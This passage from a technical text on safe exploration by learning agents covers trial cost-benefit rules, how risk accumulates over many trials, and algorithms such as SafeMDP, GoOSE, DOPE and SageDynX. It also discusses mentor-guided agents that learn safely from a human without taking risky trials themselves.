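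The fall can also make the learned model wrong or incomplete. Weber and Bryce's agent Goalie treats any change of state as proof that an action worked, so it would conclude that driving forward had succeeded and that one of its effects is to put the robot on the floor. VSLAM would look for the missing precondition but learn nothing about effects. Its models would therefore omit the fall, and a planner using them would treat another attempt as harmless.

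### Weighing a trial against future tasks

When failures have a price, the agent can compare it with what a success would bring. Suppose that:

- p is the probability that the trial fails.
- C is the cost of a failure, and c is the cost of running the trial at all.
- N is the number of tasks still to come, and v is the value of completing one.
- g is the coverage gained from a success, as a share of those tasks.

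The trial is worth running if

(1 − p) × N × g × v > c + p × C

The left side includes only successes, because a failure never enlarges the safe model. This slightly undervalues trials, since the agent can still learn from a failure to avoid pointless attempts later.

Suppose the gripper that has never put a block on a raised block has 200 tasks left, each worth $1, and 20 of them require this move. A trial takes 5 cents' worth of time, and a failure costs another 10 cents. Even if the agent estimates a 90% chance of failure, the expected gain from trying is $2 and the expected cost is 14 cents, so it should try.

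Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether it can drive from a ramp onto a loading platform. Again 200 tasks remain and a tenth need the new action, but each task is worth $30, and a fall would destroy a robot worth $30,000. A success would bring in $600, so the robot should try only if the chance of a fall is below about 2%. If nobody would replace the robot, C must also include the value of the other 180 deliveries, which the robot could have made without the ramp.

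The agent can estimate g by adding an imagined success to its data, recomputing the safe model and counting how many of its unsolved tasks now have a plan. The probability p is harder to estimate. After the failed stacking attempt, the score of the plan for the three-block tower was either 1/3 or 0.89, depending on the probabilities the agent started with. This hardly matters for the gripper, because the trial passes the rule either way. For the robot, the difference between 1% and 3% reverses the decision, and counting consistent models is not precise enough to tell them apart.

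The rule also has to account for other ways to get the answer. If a person could settle the question for a price d, the benefit would be the same, so the trial is better only if c + p × C < d. At a 1% chance of a fall, the robot's trial has an expected cost of $300. The rule allows it, but paying a technician $50 to measure the gap between the ramp and the platform would be better.

### How small risks add up

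A trial that looks acceptable alone may not be acceptable as a habit. If each trial carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 trials is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Risk per trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If a disaster means losing one robot, the owner might accept the risk. A hundred such trials on different ramps would cost an expected $30,000 in robots and gain about $59,000 in deliveries. But if the robot could fall on someone, no number of deliveries would make up for it, and there is no sensible value for C in the rule.

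The 63% depends on the trials being independent. If there is a 1% chance that a particular platform is too low, driving onto it 100 times still carries a total risk of 1%, because the outcome will be the same every time. Driving onto 100 different platforms is closer to the independent case.

For irreversible harm, the agent can instead set a fixed limit on its total risk. It adds up the estimated risk of each trial and stops before the sum exceeds the limit. If the estimates are right, the overall chance of disaster cannot exceed the sum, whether or not the trials are independent. With a limit of 1% and 100 equally risky trials, each trial can carry a risk of at most 0.01%.

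A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is that low, since an agent running a 3% risk on each trial would still have about a 5% chance of surviving 100 trials. Risk also adds up over many attempts, even when each one seems harmless. If one failed attempt in a million caused a disaster, 50,000 failed attempts would carry a risk of about 5%.

An agent whose safe model has no plan may therefore act on its optimistic model under these conditions:

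- It will notice a failure and can recover from the likely ones.
- The expected gain from the trial exceeds the expected cost.
- No simulation, demonstration or question would give the same answer for less.
- Any remaining chance of irreversible harm fits within the budget.

### Successes that leave no way back

An action can also work as intended and still leave the agent stuck. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a skier who avoids skiing into a valley with no lift. They call exploration safe if the agent, whenever it is recalled, could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, the safety level.

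Their first test is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any drop but can climb only one level at a time. A climb that is too steep fails and leaves the agent where it was, just as NOAM assumes. The danger comes from the descents, because an optimistic explorer based on R-MAX walks down into a hole and cannot climb out.

The transitions into the hole are real, so a model that is safe in Aineto and Scala's sense may include them. A plan made with such a model is guaranteed to work, but the agent may not be able to undo it. If the agent must be able to get back, the planner has to require that separately.

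Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that is likely enough to work given the agent's beliefs. A different way back in each possible model is not enough, because the agent doesn't know which model is true. If the return path goes left in one model and right in another, and the wrong turn is fatal, the agent can't tell which turn is safe.

They also simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured what it learned by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

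| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even a rover held to the strictest of these safety levels learned more than twice as much. Among the rovers with a requirement, accepting more risk led to much more exploration, but a safety level of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance of losing the rover.

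### Expanding the safe region without failing

Some agents can extend their safe region without failing first. They assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the situation causes only a small change in the danger.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, apply this idea to a rover that knows where each move leads but not which places are too dangerous. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a margin of error with each estimate. It starts from a few places known to be safe. A new place s also counts as safe if some place s′ in the current safe region satisfies

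l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible value of the safety measure at s′, d(s, s′) is the distance between the two places, L is the most the measure can change per unit of distance, and h is the lowest acceptable value.

Suppose the rover must avoid slopes above 25 degrees, and steepness changes by at most 1 degree per metre. The rover measures 18 degrees, with an error of up to 2. The pessimistic estimate is 20 degrees, so everything within 5 metres is safe. The optimistic estimate is 16 degrees, so a more precise measurement might prove that everything within 9 metres is safe. SafeMDP takes measurements where such a result could enlarge the safe region, starting with the most uncertain place. The rover enters a new place only if it can get there and back through safe places.

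Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, study a case closer to classical planning, in which actions are deterministic but the agent doesn't know where they lead. The agent assumes that the same action taken from two nearby states leads to two nearby states. Suppose an action took a robot to point P, and the robot knows that changing the starting point moves the end point by at most twice that distance. If it takes the same action half a metre from the original starting point, it must end up within 1 metre of P. If the robot knows how to get back to its starting region from everywhere in that circle, it can safely try the action and find out exactly where it leads.

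In a smooth world, consistent models can predict different results for an action even when every possible result is safe. The agent can then try the action safely and learn from which result occurs. This is impossible with SAM's or VSLAM's safe model, because the results it predicts are the same in all consistent models.

Symbolic preconditions give no such help because they provide no useful measure of how near two states are. If stacking worked when 12 candidate literals were true, the agent can't be sure it will work when only 11 are true, because the missing one may be required. A success also doesn't show how close the action came to failing. Turchetta and colleagues note that an agent cannot guarantee safe exploration if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next, and losing a precondition can cause such a change.

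Numeric preconditions fall in between. The convex hull allows a truck to act in conditions between those of past successes, and not beyond them. Measuring the margin, however, gives more information than recording only that the trip succeeded. If the truck arrives with 10 units of fuel left and is known to burn one unit per kilometre, it could have driven 10 km further.

Designers can sometimes use this to make a symbolic trial safer. A gripper could lower one block onto another, measure how much the bottom block tilts, and let go only if it stays steady. This works only when the precondition depends on a measurable quantity.

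The smoothness assumption can cause an accident if it is wrong. A ramp may be even right up to a sheer edge, so a robot that measures slope would get no warning. Distance to the edge would be a better safety measure, because it shrinks gradually as the robot approaches. The agent also has to know L, the limit on how quickly safety can change. Bıyık and colleagues note that setting such a limit too high only makes exploration less efficient, but setting it too low removes the guarantee.

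### Optimism chooses where to go, pessimism how to get there

Learning the whole safe region can waste effort if the agent needs only part of it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, add an optimistic set to focus the search. Their algorithm, GoOSE, works as follows:

1. Another algorithm, which need not be safe, proposes a destination from the optimistic set, which contains every place that might turn out to be safe and reachable.
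2. If the destination is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there.
3. If not, the agent takes measurements inside the pessimistic set that could help prove the destination safe.
4. It continues until the destination joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the other algorithm proposes a new destination.

In simulations with real Mars terrain data, GoOSE found a first safe path to its goal with 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP. These tests used the Gaussian process's margins of error directly, because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function. They therefore didn't test the exact version of GoOSE that the safety proof covers.

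NOAM, by contrast, executes its optimistic plans, so the optimistic model determines the agent's actions as well as its destination. In GoOSE, an optimistic error can waste time on an impossible destination but cannot send the agent somewhere it has not yet shown to be safe.

The same division is possible when actions have random outcomes. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and a penalty to their estimated safety cost. At first, the penalties may be so large that no policy is acceptable, so the agent follows a baseline policy that its designers already know to be safe. In the paper's tests, an older algorithm stayed with the baseline for long periods because its pessimistic penalties discouraged exploration. DOPE explored sooner because it was optimistic about the effects of actions as well as their rewards.

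DOPE's guarantee limits only the expected cost of an episode. A policy that crashes with probability 0.01 in each episode satisfies a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode. Over 100 independent episodes, an agent following that policy has a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

### Learning to fly without a reset

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), offers a guarantee for the entire run and never returns the agent to a starting state by hand. Their main example is a drone that doesn't know exactly how it will respond to its controls. It keeps a set of all the response models that fit its data, much like a version space, and repeats these steps:

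1. Find a way of flying for the next few seconds that avoids every forbidden state and ends in a known safe region, whichever model in the set is true.
2. Among these options, choose one that would pass through an uncertain situation according to at least one of the models.
3. Fly it and record what happens.
4. Remove the models that no longer fit, and return to step 1. Stop when no safe option leads to enough uncertainty.

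The drone may never reach the situation it was aiming for, because the model it used to choose the route may be wrong, but it learns something either way. If it stays close to the predicted route, it reaches the uncertain situation and takes a measurement there. If it drifts away, it learns that the prediction was wrong somewhere along the route. PLEX also learns from surprises, but a PLEX agent may have an accident at any step, whereas the drone has already checked that every possible drift is safe.

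As with action models, the sets are nested. Every policy in the pessimistic set is truly safe, and every truly safe policy is in the optimistic set. A second algorithm, SageDynX, uses this to decide when to stop exploring. It calculates the highest reward that any policy in the optimistic set might earn and the reward that the best pessimistic policy is sure to earn. It stops when the two are so close that further exploration could add little reward. Until then, the drone always has a safe way back but can keep exploring without returning.

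With a probability chosen in advance, the drone stays within its limits at every moment of the run. This is a budget for total risk, so it does not build up from one trial to the next. It depends on several kinds of prior knowledge:

- which states are forbidden
- a region where the drone can stay safely under every model in the set
- limits on how sharply its response can change
- a limit on random disturbances.

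Even so, the drone cannot discover every safe policy. Suppose a robot is heading down a ramp with a gap at the end. At full speed it would clear the gap, and at walking pace it could stop in time, but at any speed in between it would fall in. Prajapat and colleagues call policies like the full-speed one disconnected, because the agent cannot reach them gradually without trying unsafe ones.

SageDynX was tested in simulation on a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car on a racetrack. The tests measured how far each agent fell short of one that knew the true model from the start. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX's total shortfall was about a tenth that of either an agent that never learned or one that explored before starting the task.

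### Why exploring everything can destroy an agent

These agents accept that some questions will remain unanswered. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what can happen to an agent that does not. They consider agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer program could describe. They assume that the real environment never offers almost perfect rewards forever. The argument then runs as follows:

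1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after a certain number of attempts.
2. There is a possible environment that looks the same so far, but where one more attempt would bring the highest reward forever.
3. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can never stop for good.
4. If the agent keeps getting the opportunity to do something that has at least a probability ε of destroying it, it will take that opportunity again and again. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

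The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for having no further opportunity to destroy itself. This is the earlier 63% calculation continued forever. Meeting the standard of optimality doesn't protect the agent, because a destroyed agent is still doing as well as it can from its current state.

A learner of deterministic action models is in a better position because it considers far fewer environments. One trial can settle whether an action works in a particular state, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it forever. But even one trial might destroy the agent. OLAM, for example, stops only when it can't reach any informative experiments. If nobody has shown it what happens at the edge of a ramp, driving off counts as informative, so the agent may eventually try it.

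An agent that weighs rewards can leave such questions open. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment, which may never come, and a reward of 1 every time after that. At the start, the agent assigns a 25% chance that the second action already works. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still fails at step 100, the agent assigns only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever work. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, though it may be missing a better reward.

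Mehta and colleagues' idea of an adequate model gives planners a similar way to avoid risky exploration. An agent that can already solve every task it will face does not need to find out what is beyond the edge of the ramp.

### Getting the answer without the accident

If the agent does need the answer, it may have safer ways to get it. Cohen and colleagues list several from earlier research, including simulated exploration for driving agents. A robot can drive off a simulated ramp repeatedly without damage. But success in a simulator shows only that the action worked there, so it lowers the estimated risk of the real trial but does not eliminate it.

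A human demonstration can give a cautious agent the successful example it lacks. A person can steer the robot onto the platform slowly, with someone ready to catch it, and the safe model can then include the action. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen its human mentor take that action there. After a single demonstration, SAM also allows the action in other states where all the remaining candidate preconditions hold.

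An agent can also ask for help only when it needs it. Earlier systems asked when a low reward seemed likely or when the current state did not resemble any familiar one. An agent with two planning models can also ask when a task has a plan in the complete model but none in the safe one. It can work out what to ask from the steps in that plan that the safe model does not allow. For the three-block tower, the gripper only needs to ask whether it can put a block on another block that is not on the table.

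Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over time, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The proof requires that Mentee doesn't keep looking further ahead as it ages. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be trustworthy enough not to cause a disaster.

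Cohen and colleagues agree that letting the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions is better than having the mentor act, provided the mentor can recognise every danger. But a person may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, and may also fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it. A mentor who only vetoes might therefore allow a sequence that a mentor who acts would avoid.

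Finally, people can tell the agent in advance which states it must never enter, as Prajapat and colleagues do. An agent with a symbolic model also needs some limit on what an untested action could do, including when it fails. Without one, its complete model allows almost any result from an action it has never tried, including forbidden ones, so strict avoidance would rule out every first trial. An agent that knows a failed grasp can at worst knock over a neighbouring block can experiment freely above an ordinary table. But if it knows only that the floor ends somewhere beyond the ramp, it should stay away from the edge until someone tells it more.
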